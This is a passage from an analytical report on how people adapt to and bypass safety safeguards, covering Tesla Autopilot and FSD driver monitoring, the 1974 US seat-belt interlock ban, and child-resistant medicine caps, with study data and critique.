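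*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the warnings in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022. A message asked the driver to turn the wheel slightly, and a blue light flashed on the screen. If the driver didn't respond, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded, followed by two more. Finally, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the trip. After this *lockout*, the driver can still continue the trip by driving manually.

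### How drivers adapted

For the study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. 98% of the alerts ended before any sound played.

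| Week | Alerts that didn't escalate, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers got better at stopping the warnings before they escalated, but they also triggered more of them. A rough calculation from the study's averages gives 16 minutes of active alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth. Drivers' lapses seem to have become shorter but more frequent.

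In the fourth week, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher than in the first, and the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving was nine points higher. When an alert came on while their hands were off the wheel, they took about 2.8 seconds to put one back, no faster than before. But after the alert ended, they took their hands off again about a second sooner.

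This trade could still make driving safer, because long lapses are generally more dangerous than short ones. The study can't show whether it does, since it analyzed only the seconds around each alert and didn't measure crash risk. Participants were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, which may explain some of the change.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the decline mostly reflects a change in that driver's behavior. Mueller and colleagues take the decline as a sign that lockouts deter misuse, which is plausible, since a lockout takes away something the driver wants. Lockouts don't seem to be rare among owners. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that about 40% of people who used Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had at some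 point switched off and would not restart, although some of them had confused a brief suspension with a lockout.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, measured distraction more directly. It covers about 8,620 miles of highway driving by 29 people in the Boston area, who each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks between 2016 and 2019. It measured how often they did something else that needed their hands and eyes, such as using a phone or eating. Volvo's software changed twice during the study, so the results cover three groups.

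| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| Between the updates | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| After both updates | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

The large increases in the first two groups come from very little driving. Each used Pilot Assist for about three hours in total, and the 25% figure is based on roughly 36 minutes. The third group used it for 26 hours and was distracted about twice as often with it as without it, although the difference in the last two weeks could be due to chance. Drivers also chose when to turn it on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat or use their phones.

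The second update made the warnings more insistent, yet the group that had it was the most distracted. People in that group also drove more than twice as much as those in either other group, and their training had emphasized the benefits of automation, so the result doesn't show that the new warnings backfired.

### Passing the check without watching the road

A torque sensor can miss the hands of an attentive driver who is holding the wheel still, and a driver who is reading a phone can end the warning by nudging the wheel. In the Autopilot study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel before 52% of the alerts that didn't escalate, and before eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed the driver's hands.

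These false alarms can distract drivers. During alerts that didn't escalate, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% to 56%, mostly because they looked at the screen that displayed the warning. Frequent false alarms may also cause habituation, as they may with browser warnings.

Drivers learn which movement ends the warning and how long they can wait before making it, without necessarily becoming more aware of the traffic ahead. A nudge shows that the driver is awake and can respond, but it can't show whether the driver has noticed a stopped truck.

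Cameras measure attention more directly, but they can also miss distraction. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which monitors the driver with a camera, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed three people. The cars' data showed that neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact. The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. It also found that the monitoring system missed glances away from the road and couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in front of it, such as a phone.

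Ford's monitoring had done comparatively well in tests. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 systems from nine manufacturers, one as acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two as marginal and 11 as poor. To meet IIHS's standard for reminders, a car has to give two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. Within 20 seconds, it has to add a third kind or start slowing down. If the driver still doesn't respond, it should also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

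None of the 14 systems met every requirement for driver monitoring. Ford's two came closest, and IIHS also rated their reminders good. But it rated both systems poor overall, partly because drivers could use them without other safety features. Two crashes show that fatal inattention is still possible with monitoring that scores relatively well, though they can't show that Ford's monitoring is worse than its competitors'. The ratings measure a car's response when a tester deliberately breaks the rules, not how often ordinary drivers miss a hazard.

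IIHS also gave lower ratings to systems that switch off whenever the driver steers, because this design makes it less convenient to do something a safe driver should do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose systems stayed on when they steered were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in a situation most people would find unnerving. The survey compared owners of different brands, who may differ in other ways, but letting drivers steer without restarting the system still seems sensible.

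### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, spent more than two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency analyzed 956 crashes and excluded about half, for example because the other driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering and the car left the road. The other 145 happened on slippery roads.

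NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's "weak driver engagement system" didn't suit how much the car could do. The crash counts don't show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less likely per mile, because they include no comparison with manual driving. But a safeguard can be inadequate even if the product is safer overall than the alternative.

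In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads. In its filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) notes, however, that Tesla didn't agree with the agency's findings. The remedy was a software update, so owners didn't have to visit a dealer. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), 98.6% of the cars had received it by mid-2025.

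Tesla's five-part update included larger alerts on some models, closer monitoring of drivers just after they turned Autopilot on, and stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week, much longer than a one-trip lockout.

The fifth part of the update was an optional setting that switches off automatic steering and cruise control together, so the car slows noticeably if the driver turns the wheel by accident. In the usual setup, only the automatic steering switches off. The car keeps its speed, and the driver may not realize that it has stopped steering. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA objects that the setting was off by default on recalled cars and that drivers could easily turn it on or off, even while driving.

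This objection seems strong. People tend to keep default settings, and the drivers most likely to confuse the two states are probably not the ones who would search the menus for a fix. Tesla may have worried that changing a familiar control without asking would also confuse drivers, but it could have turned the setting on and explained the change. The 98.6% figure measures uptake of the whole update, not how many drivers use this setting.

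In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had found 20 crashes in updated cars, including five in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering, the problem that the optional setting addresses. The agency also ran tests before and after the update in which the camera couldn't see the driver, and found no difference in when the warnings began. The 20 crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures.

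Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, was harsher. He accused Tesla of trying "to do the least possible remedy" (Transport Topics, *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*). The outcome of the inquiry is unclear.

### Looser checks in newer Tesla software

Tesla has since moved toward looser checks in Full Self-Driving (FSD). This more capable system also changes lanes and obeys traffic signals, but the driver must still supervise it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that strict checks can make people less safe. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his claim that drivers switch to manual driving to read their messages "so the computer doesn't yell at them", and then steer with their knees.

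That July, Musk told investors that Tesla would "loosen up" on how closely drivers had to watch the road as it became confident about safety in different areas, according to a MarketBeat transcript (2025). In December, a user asked whether drivers could text while using FSD version 14.2.1. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", and safety experts pointed out that this was illegal, Fortune (2025) reported. His answer conflicts with Tesla's official position that drivers must be fully attentive.

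Musk's argument is reasonable in principle, because a driver who turns FSD off to text loses its protection when they most need it. But loosening the check may also lead people to text more. Suppose that all texting now happens with FSD off, and that texting with it on would be half as dangerous. Allowing people to text with FSD on would then reduce harm only if total texting time less than doubled. In the Volvo group with the most data, distraction was about twice as common with the automation on. FSD is far more capable than that old system, so the real risk of texting with it on may be lower than in this example, but Musk gave no figures for the risk or the amount of texting.

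There is little evidence that warnings discourage many drivers from using partial automation. Drivers told IIHS that reminders were only mildly annoying, unlike lockouts. In IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a survey of more than 1,000 drivers, most preferred automation with safeguards. The Volvo drivers who got the most insistent warnings also used Pilot Assist the most. This evidence isn't conclusive, because drivers may not behave as they say in surveys and the Volvo groups had different training. Tesla could test Musk's claim by counting how often drivers turn FSD off for a minute and then back on, and seeing whether they did this less after it loosened the checks.

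Tesla could also make monitoring less annoying without tolerating distraction. Fewer false alarms would help attentive drivers, and checking for phone use during manual driving too would remove the advantage of turning FSD off.

Musk's argument also doesn't apply to sleeping drivers, since drivers don't turn FSD off in order to sleep. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) also describes dozens of cases in the US and Canada. The videos can't show how common this is or whether looser checks caused it, and some may be staged. But if even a few are genuine, the monitoring failed to wake or stop drivers who were obviously inattentive.

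In September 2026 Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the US government whether NHTSA had tested how Tesla's safeguards perform when something interferes with the camera. NHTSA already had two other investigations of FSD open, one into traffic violations and crashes, the other into how it handles poor visibility. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file behind FSD's European approval sealed. While it is sealed, outside researchers can't check what evidence Tesla gave that the monitoring works.

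## The 1974 seat-belt interlock

American drivers were silencing safety warnings in their cars long before Autopilot existed. In the early 1970s, when few people wore seat belts, the US government first required a buzzer to remind them, then an interlock that stopped the car from starting until belts were fastened. In 1974 Congress banned the government from requiring either the interlock or a long buzzer. Researchers measured seat-belt use before, during and after these requirements, so how people reacted is much better documented than it is for most AI products.

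### Buzzers and knots

From January 1972, nearly all new cars had a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone put the car in gear while a front-seat occupant was unbelted. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a report to Congress, describes how drivers kept the warning off by buckling the belt once and leaving it tucked behind the seat, or by leaving a knot in it so that it couldn't retract.

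*Effectiveness of Safety Belt Warning and Interlock Systems* (Cohen and Brown, 1973) lists several early studies with conflicting results on whether the buzzer increased belt use. Ford found that 54% of owners with the buzzer wore belts, compared with 29% of owners without it. IIHS found 18% with the buzzer and 16% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How long people had owned their cars may explain part of the conflict. In a later Ford study, belt use was about 17% lower among people who had owned a car with the buzzer for three months than among those who had owned one for a month.

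### A car that wouldn't start

NHTSA preferred passive protection such as airbags. When that was delayed, the agency required a starter interlock as a stopgap on cars built from August 15, 1973. The driver had to sit down, fasten the belt and start the engine, in that order. A belt that was already buckled when the driver sat down didn't count, so drivers could no longer get around the system by leaving it buckled. The new cars also had a shoulder belt permanently attached to the lap belt. In older cars, people had often left the separate shoulder belt folded away.

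Cohen and Brown tested the interlock in rental cars in Fayetteville, North Carolina, before the requirement took effect. Counters in the trunk recorded every engine start and every time someone pulled out the belt.

| System in the rental car | Drivers interviewed | Trips with a belt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 23% |
| Buzzer and light | 300 | 51% |
| Buzzer and light that required sitting down first | 287 | 49% |
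| Interlock, buzzer and light | 94 | 56% |

All three systems worked better than no system, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. Nearly a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. In an earlier government test, interlocks had produced 95% belt use, but the drivers were government employees in government cars.

The interlock raised belt use on ordinary streets much more than the buzzer did. In a study by Robertson (1975), which the Transportation Research Board summarizes, observers watched drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities. Of the drivers in 1974 models, 59% wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 models. Among 1972 models, the figures were 25% with the buzzer and 23% without it.

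Tampering probably explains much of the difference between the results in rental cars and on the streets. Someone who rents a car for a few days has little reason to knot the belt, while an owner who does it once silences the warning for months. A rental test can therefore make an easily silenced warning look almost as effective as one that is harder to defeat.

### How the gain shrank

NHTSA commissioned a larger study in 19 cities. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) found that 67% of drivers in 1974 models wore a belt, compared with about 28% in 1973 models. But the 67% is an average for February to October 1974, and belt use fell considerably during that period. *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1976) followed the same models into 1975. The figures below include front-seat passengers.

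| Month | 1974 models, lap and shoulder belt | 1974 models, any belt | 1973 models, any belt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1974 | 64% | 76% | 27% |
| July 1974 | 44% | 73% | 24% |
| October 1974 | 41% | 51% | 28% |
| June 1975 | 35% | 43% | 20% |

In February 1974, belt use was 49 percentage points higher in cars sold with interlocks than in the previous year's models. By June 1975 the gap had fallen to 23 points, about half its earlier size.

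People seem to have given up the shoulder belt first. Until July, most still wore some kind of belt, but a growing number put the shoulder part under an arm or behind their back. Then total use fell by 22 percentage points in three months, faster than one would expect if owners were only gradually learning how to defeat the device. Congress was debating a ban on the interlock by then, which may have encouraged people to disconnect it, though the study can't show whether it did.

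In telephone interviews with 2,226 drivers of 1974 models, 33% said that someone had disconnected the interlock, usually by unplugging the sensor under the seat. Another 13% said they tricked it, for example by buckling the belt behind their back or hooking it to the door handle. All of these are bypasses as this report uses the term. Unplugging the sensor was the most attractive because drivers had to do it only once, as with the knot.

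A further 23% wanted to disconnect the interlock but hadn't. About a third of these drivers said they had never got around to it, and about a fifth said it was too complicated. A little effort or difficulty can therefore keep a safeguard in place for a while, but this protection probably weakens with time. Among people who had owned their car for up to six months, 30% had a disconnected interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

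Drivers had understandable complaints. Only 31% called the shoulder belt comfortable, and 19% reported a fault in the interlock, most often that the car wouldn't start even with the belt fastened. About half of those faults were still unrepaired. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* adds that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, because the sensor registered it as a passenger. Some drivers also wanted to warm up the engine or move the car a few feet in the driveway, which is not very dangerous without a belt.

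### The ban

The interlock was unpopular even with many people who wore their belts. In the interviews, 59% of drivers had an unfavorable impression of it and 36% a favorable one. Among those who usually wore both belts, 41% had an unfavorable impression. NHTSA could have concluded from belt counts at traffic lights that the policy was working, because the counts couldn't measure how many people resented buckling up.

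Many of them wrote to Congress. TIME's *A No to Belts and Bags* reports that House members, impressed by the volume and vehemence of the mail, voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement. President Gerald Ford signed the ban in October 1974, about 14 months after the interlock became compulsory. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), Ford praised the interlock's aim and urged Americans to buckle up, but called the device "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

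A driver who unplugged the interlock mostly gave up their own protection, but the ban took the interlock away from future buyers who would have tolerated or even liked it. Political backlash can therefore make a safeguard fail even if it works well for most of its users. In the earlier formula, backlash can reduce k, the share of people who keep a safeguard, to zero in every new product at once.

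The public might have accepted a different strict device. The Transportation Research Board points out that NHTSA introduced the interlock without extensive trials, when no state required people to wear belts and many people found them clumsy. With comfortable belts and reliable sensors, fewer people might have complained. But better engineering wouldn't have answered Ford's objection, which was to compulsion.

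### The warnings that Congress left

Congress also barred NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. This may have been the more harmful part of the ban. For a short time, dealers sold 1975 models with the interlock disconnected but a continuous light and buzzer still working. In these cars, the driver still had to sit down before buckling, so a knotted belt didn't silence the buzzer. The 1976 survey by Westefeld and Phillips compared these cars with other 1975 models.

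| System when the car was delivered | Drivers who said they usually wore a belt | System later disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 50% | 36% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 20% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 4% |
| None | 24% | Not applicable |

The continuous buzzer did better than the stricter interlock. Observers had also seen some of these drivers on the road and found a similar gap. In that group, 65% wore belts in cars with the continuous buzzer, and 50% did in cars delivered with an interlock. One likely reason is that more people left the buzzer connected.

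But nobody assigned these systems at random. Drivers had to remember which system their car had when they bought it, and those who hated belts may have been more likely to remember an interlock. The survey also took place after the ban, when owners could legally have an interlock removed. It is good evidence that a persistent reminder can work, but weaker evidence that a reminder would have worked better than the interlock if both had stayed compulsory.

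The short warning that replaced the interlock barely increased belt use. For *Effectiveness of Various Safety Belt Warning Systems*, Westefeld and Phillips (1976) fitted 818 rental cars in Phoenix with different warning systems or none, and observers recorded belt use as people returned the cars. The Transportation Research Board gives the rate for wearing both lap and shoulder belts as 13.1% with an eight-second warning and 12.8% with no warning.

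The Phoenix study also tested stronger systems that the law still allowed. A light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a requirement to sit down before buckling, raised the use of any belt to 23.5%, compared with 14.5% without a warning. Neither feature made a detectable difference without the other. This makes sense because a knotted belt turns off even a permanent light, and people can wait out a warning that stops by itself. NHTSA nevertheless required only the short warning, and the Transportation Research Board found no scientific basis for its eight-second limit.

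Belt use then fell further. Automotive Fleet's *Seat Belt Usage Down* (1977) reports that NHTSA's observers found belts on 29.2% of drivers in 1974 models and 19.8% in 1977 models. Drivers of the 1974 models may have worn belts more often because some interlocks still worked or because some drivers had acquired the habit. The interlock may have had some lasting effect, but most of the original gain had disappeared.

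### Who goes without a belt

By about 2002, roughly 75% of Americans in front seats wore belts. Among drivers in severe crashes, the figure was only about 40%, according to the Transportation Research Board. If unbelted drivers were 25% of those on the road but 60% of those in severe crashes, they were about 4.5 times as likely as belted drivers to be in one:

(60 ÷ 25) / (40 ÷ 75) = 4.5

Some of this difference may come from the belts themselves. If researchers classified crashes as severe because someone was badly hurt, belts would have kept many belted drivers out of the count. Belts roughly halve the risk of serious injury in a car, so the underlying difference in risk could be closer to two to one. But some difference probably remains, because unbelted drivers also had more traffic violations and arrests and drank more alcohol.

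Even a two-to-one difference in risk has a large effect. Belts reduce the risk of death in a car crash by about 45%. If everyone had the same risk, belt use of 75% would prevent 34% of deaths. If the unbelted quarter had twice the risk of everyone else, the same belt use would prevent only 27%. If that quarter then buckled up, belts would save two-thirds as many lives among them as among the other three-quarters.

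Some people who refuse a safeguard are not at high risk, however. In the 19-city study, people in heavy luxury cars wore belts less often than people in the smallest cars, perhaps because they felt safer. Heavy cars do protect their occupants better in many crashes. But 43% of people who drove at least 20,000 miles a year had a disconnected interlock, compared with 28% of those who drove under 10,000. Frequent drivers have more chances to crash, and they also had more occasions to be annoyed by the interlock.

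People also went without belts for different reasons. In a national survey, about a fifth of drivers said they wore belts most or some of the time, often because they forgot or were making a short trip. About 4% rarely or never wore one, mostly because they disliked belts or resented being told to use them. A reminder could help the first group a lot. The second group is much smaller but has a high crash risk, and a reminder gives them no new reason to buckle up.

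### Automatic belts and airbags

After the ban, NHTSA returned to passive protection. In 1984 US Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in automatic belts or airbags from the 1987 models. They first turned to automatic belts. In the most popular design, a motor moved the shoulder belt into place along a track above the door, but the occupant still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. Someone who didn't could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash.

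General Motors attached both parts of the belt to the door, so that closing the door drew the belt around the occupant. People were meant to leave the belt buckled and slip in and out behind it. Almost everyone unlatched it to get out and then used it like an ordinary belt, so it protected them only if they buckled it again. Belt use still rose in these cars, but the "automatic" belt depended on its users much more than its name suggests.

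Airbags solved this problem, but they are much less protective than belts. The Transportation Research Board estimates that airbags alone reduce deaths by about 10%, so they work best as a supplement to belts. Some airbags also injured or killed children, so even this model case of passive protection needed an override. NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress* describes how the agency responded in 1996 with stronger warning labels, less forceful airbags and a plan to let dealers deactivate the airbags of any owner who asked.

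### Belt laws

Dole's order also said the requirement for automatic protection might be dropped if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers responded by lobbying heavily for such laws. The states missed the target, so the requirement stayed, but most Americans soon lived under a belt law.

New York's seat-belt law, the first, took effect in December 1984. Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that belt use among drivers rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990, and that front-seat use reached 91.3% in 2025. Other things changed over those years, including the comfort of belts, but comparisons between states also suggest that laws matter. In 2002, belt use was 80% in states where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in the others, where police in nearly every state could ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something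 else. Safety+Health's *NHTSA* puts the figures for 2013 at 91% and 80%.

*Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites research that found a 14% rise in belt use when states switched to tougher laws. States with tougher laws may have had more cautious drivers to begin with, but that can't as easily explain a rise within the same states. Enforcement seems to matter too. In surveys from 1998 and 1999, belt use averaged six percentage points higher in states where a ticket cost at least $30.

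Americans accepted fines for not wearing seat belts after rejecting the interlock, though they hadn't obviously wanted either. In a 1978 survey, people preferred automatic protection by two to one over being forced to wear belts by a device or a law. The laws may have survived partly because they were less intrusive from day to day. An unbelted driver could still start the car, and most trips ended without a ticket. States also introduced the laws one at a time, often with weak enforcement that they could tighten later, while the interlock arrived in every new car in the same model year.

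### A second try

The 1974 ban restricted what NHTSA could require, but carmakers could still install stronger systems. Ford introduced a reminder that chimed and flashed on and off for up to five minutes, and preliminary research found that it raised drivers' belt use by 7%. In NHTSA interviews, nearly two-thirds of part-time belt users called such reminders acceptable.

General Motors later offered an interlock on some 2015 fleet models. The engine starts normally, but the driver can't shift into gear for 30 seconds unless the people in front are buckled. After that, the driver can shift even if someone is still unbuckled.

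IIHS tested a gearshift interlock on 32 people in Maryland who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a seat belt and admitted that they didn't always buckle up. They all drove a Chevrolet Cruze with a belt reminder for a week. In the second week, half had the interlock and half kept the reminder. The participants thought they were comparing versions of the car. The Day reports that the interlock group wore belts for 89% of their travel time in the second week, up from 85% in the first, while belt use in the other group fell from 77% to 69%.

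Most of the interlock's apparent advantage therefore came from the other group getting worse. The trial had 16 people in each group and only a week of use, so it can't show whether the benefit would last. The 1974 interlock also looked best at the start. Six of the 16 people with the device had already sat on the belt, waited out the 30 seconds or unbuckled during a trip. IIHS estimated that gearshift interlocks could save at least 718 lives a year in the US, but that is a lot to infer from such a small trial.

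The evidence on acceptance is more encouraging. About 80% of participants said they would accept a gearshift interlock in their own car, while only 32% favored one that blocked the ignition. However, the gearshift interlock at first blocked all 16 participants who regularly wore belts and didn't need it, because they were in the habit of shifting into gear before buckling up.

A 2012 law let NHTSA require reminders longer than eight seconds and let carmakers use interlocks to meet some federal safety requirements. The agency took until January 2025 to publish a rule that requires longer warnings for the front seats and adds warnings for the rear seats. The rule, which doesn't require an interlock, originally gave carmakers until September 2026 to comply for the front seats and September 2027 for the rear.

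## Child-resistant medicine caps

Child-resistant caps and seat-belt buzzers came into use in the United States at about the same time. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and in 1972 the Food and Drug Administration required the caps on aspirin. Regulators later extended the requirement to other products, including turpentine, antifreeze and most oral prescription medicines. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) now administers the rules.

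Opening a typical cap takes two movements at once, such as pushing down while turning. Most adults can do this in seconds, but most small children can't work it out quickly. The current rules, eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, define child-resistant packaging as significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but don't require it to stop every child. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes caps mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in.

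A child-resistant cap is active protection in practice, because an adult has to close it properly after every dose. It looks passive because the child it protects doesn't have to do anything.

Adults can also legally avoid the caps. A manufacturer may sell one size of a nonprescription medicine with an ordinary cap if the label says it is for households without young children, and anyone can ask a pharmacist for an ordinary cap on a prescription. Congress intended these options for elderly and disabled people. They may also have helped the cap requirement outlast the one for belt interlocks, which drivers had no legal way to decline.

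### Caps that adults can open

Testers give the package to pairs of children aged 42 to 51 months. If either child hasn't opened it after five minutes, the testers demonstrate how, tell the children that they can use their teeth, and give them another five minutes. According to CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*, the package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it in the first five minutes and at least 80% fail over the full ten.

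Packages must also pass a test with adults. For more than 20 years, the test used 100 people aged 18 to 45, and 90% of them had to open and reclose the package within five minutes, much longer than most people would spend on a medicine bottle. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) reports that 22% to 64% of 800 adults in this age group found typical packages difficult to use, depending on the type of package. Up to 44% of people aged 61 to 75 couldn't open packages that had passed the test.

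Many people responded by defeating the caps. The CPSC cites a survey of about 3,000 consumers.

| What people did | Number | Share who did it because the cap was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Left the cap off | 313 | 42% |
| Moved the contents to another container | 389 | 43% |
| Replaced the cap with an ordinary one | 232 | 59% |

Some people may have done more than one of these things, so the share who had defeated a cap could be from 13% to 31%. In a separate study of young children who had swallowed medicines, 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging but weren't properly secured in it at the time. Another 40% had never been in such packaging.

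A cap that is harder to open can protect fewer children if adults leave it unsecured more often. The CPSC estimates that a package without a working child-resistant cap keeps out less than 9% of children. Suppose one cap stops 80% of children when secured and adults leave it unsecured 20% of the time, while a stiffer cap stops 95% when secured but adults leave it unsecured 35% of the time. If unsecured packages stop 9% of children, the first cap stops about 66% of children overall and the stiffer one about 65%.

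Since January 1998, the adults who test most products have been 50 to 70 years old. They get five minutes to open one package, then one minute to open and reclose another, and 90% of them have to succeed. This rules out the worst designs, such as the two hardest packages in the CPSC's earlier tests. Those had passed with younger adults, at 95.3% and 92.5%, but fewer than 80% of people aged 51 to 70 could use them.

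Manufacturers were able to make caps easier for adults to open without making them easier for children. With some newer designs, 95% to 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could open the cap, and 97% to 100% of children could not.

### The lulling effect

The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the caps hadn't reduced poisonings. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he suggested that parents might cancel the benefit by leaving caps off because they were hard to open, or by trusting "child proof" bottles too much and leaving them within a child's reach.

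These problems need different remedies, because an easier cap should help with the first but could make the second worse if more people use the caps and then rely on them. Other safeguards can also create false confidence. A parent might stop checking on a teenager at night, for example, because they believe ChatGPT's Quiet Hours are working.

Viscusi found no shift in the trend of aspirin poisonings after 1972, but he did find an increase for painkillers more broadly. His conclusion, quoted in Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, gives rates of 1.1 poisonings per 1,000 children under five in 1971 and 1.5 in 1980. Growing sales explained part of the rise, but 47% of it came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. Viscusi put this at 3,500 extra poisonings a year. (The blog mistakes these for deaths, which were far rarer.)

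The figures are roughly consistent. The rise was 0.4 per 1,000, and 47% of that is about 0.19 per 1,000, or about 3,200 poisonings a year among roughly 17 million children. Rounding in the published rates could account for the difference.

Viscusi attributes the increase to parents deciding how careful to be with their medicines as a group. If a family keeps its medicines together and stops storing them on a high shelf because the aspirin has a safety cap, bottles without safety caps also come within reach. Other painkillers, such as acetaminophen, could then poison more children even if the aspirin cap worked.

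This is plausible, but the data don't directly show how parents stored their medicines. Families may also have switched their children from aspirin to acetaminophen. A larger share of acetaminophen bottles would then have gone to homes with small children, and adjusting for total sales wouldn't account for that. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), Viscusi acknowledged that he couldn't separate the rule's exact contribution from that of other changes in behavior during the 1970s.

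Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, reports that most aspirin poisonings involved bottles with safety caps, and that these bottles' share of poisonings was higher than their share of sales. This could happen even if the caps worked. Ordinary bottles carried a label saying they were for households without young children, so families with young children presumably bought more of the capped ones. A fair comparison would include only homes with young children.

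Government figures were also much more favorable to the caps than Viscusi's. CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* reports that emergency visits by children who had swallowed products covered by the rules fell from 48,000 in 1974 to 34,000 in 1981, while visits for other products rose from 51,000 to 56,000. Even if carelessness caused all of that rise, the rise was much smaller than the fall for covered products.

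The two accounts differ partly because Viscusi looked for a change in the trend. Suppose aspirin poisonings were already falling by 8% a year before the caps. If they continued to fall at that rate, they would halve in about eight years, but he would attribute none of the decline to the caps. This is a sensible precaution, but people replaced their old bottles gradually and Viscusi had only about eight years of data after the rule, so he could have missed a moderate benefit.

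When the CPSC revised the adult test in 1995, a commenter warned that people who switched to easier caps might become less vigilant. The agency called this speculative and said it knew of no evidence that people had become less vigilant when child-resistant caps were introduced. That seems too dismissive, since Viscusi had published evidence of this, though disputable, eleven years earlier.

### Deaths instead of poisonings

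Later studies by Gregory Rodgers found a large benefit. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996), he analyzed deaths of children under five from 1964 to 1992 and estimated that the caps reduced the death rate from prescription medicines by 45%, preventing about 460 deaths from 1974 onward. In a separate study of aspirin, he estimated a 34% reduction, or about 90 deaths prevented from 1973 to 1990.

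| | Viscusi | Rodgers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Poisonings | Deaths |
| Period after the caps | To 1980 | To 1990 for aspirin, 1992 for prescription medicines |
| Main adjustments | Earlier trend, sales | Long-term safety trends, consumption |
| Conclusion | No benefit for aspirin, more poisonings from other painkillers | 34% fewer deaths from aspirin, 45% fewer from prescription medicines |

Both could be partly right. A child who takes several minutes to open a bottle may swallow two tablets instead of twenty before a parent arrives. That child still counts as a poisoning but is much less likely to die. The caps could therefore save lives while barely changing the number of poisonings. Poisoning counts also depend on how readily parents seek help and how well hospitals and poison centers record cases, while deaths are harder to miss.

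Deaths are also an imperfect measure because they are rare, so a few cases can noticeably change the yearly total, and because they depend on medical treatment as well as on how much a child swallows. Rodgers adjusted for long-term improvements in child safety, but if the treatment of poisoning improved faster than child safety in general, his estimate of the lives saved by the caps would include some saved by better treatment. He also had no comparison group of American children whose medicines never had the caps.

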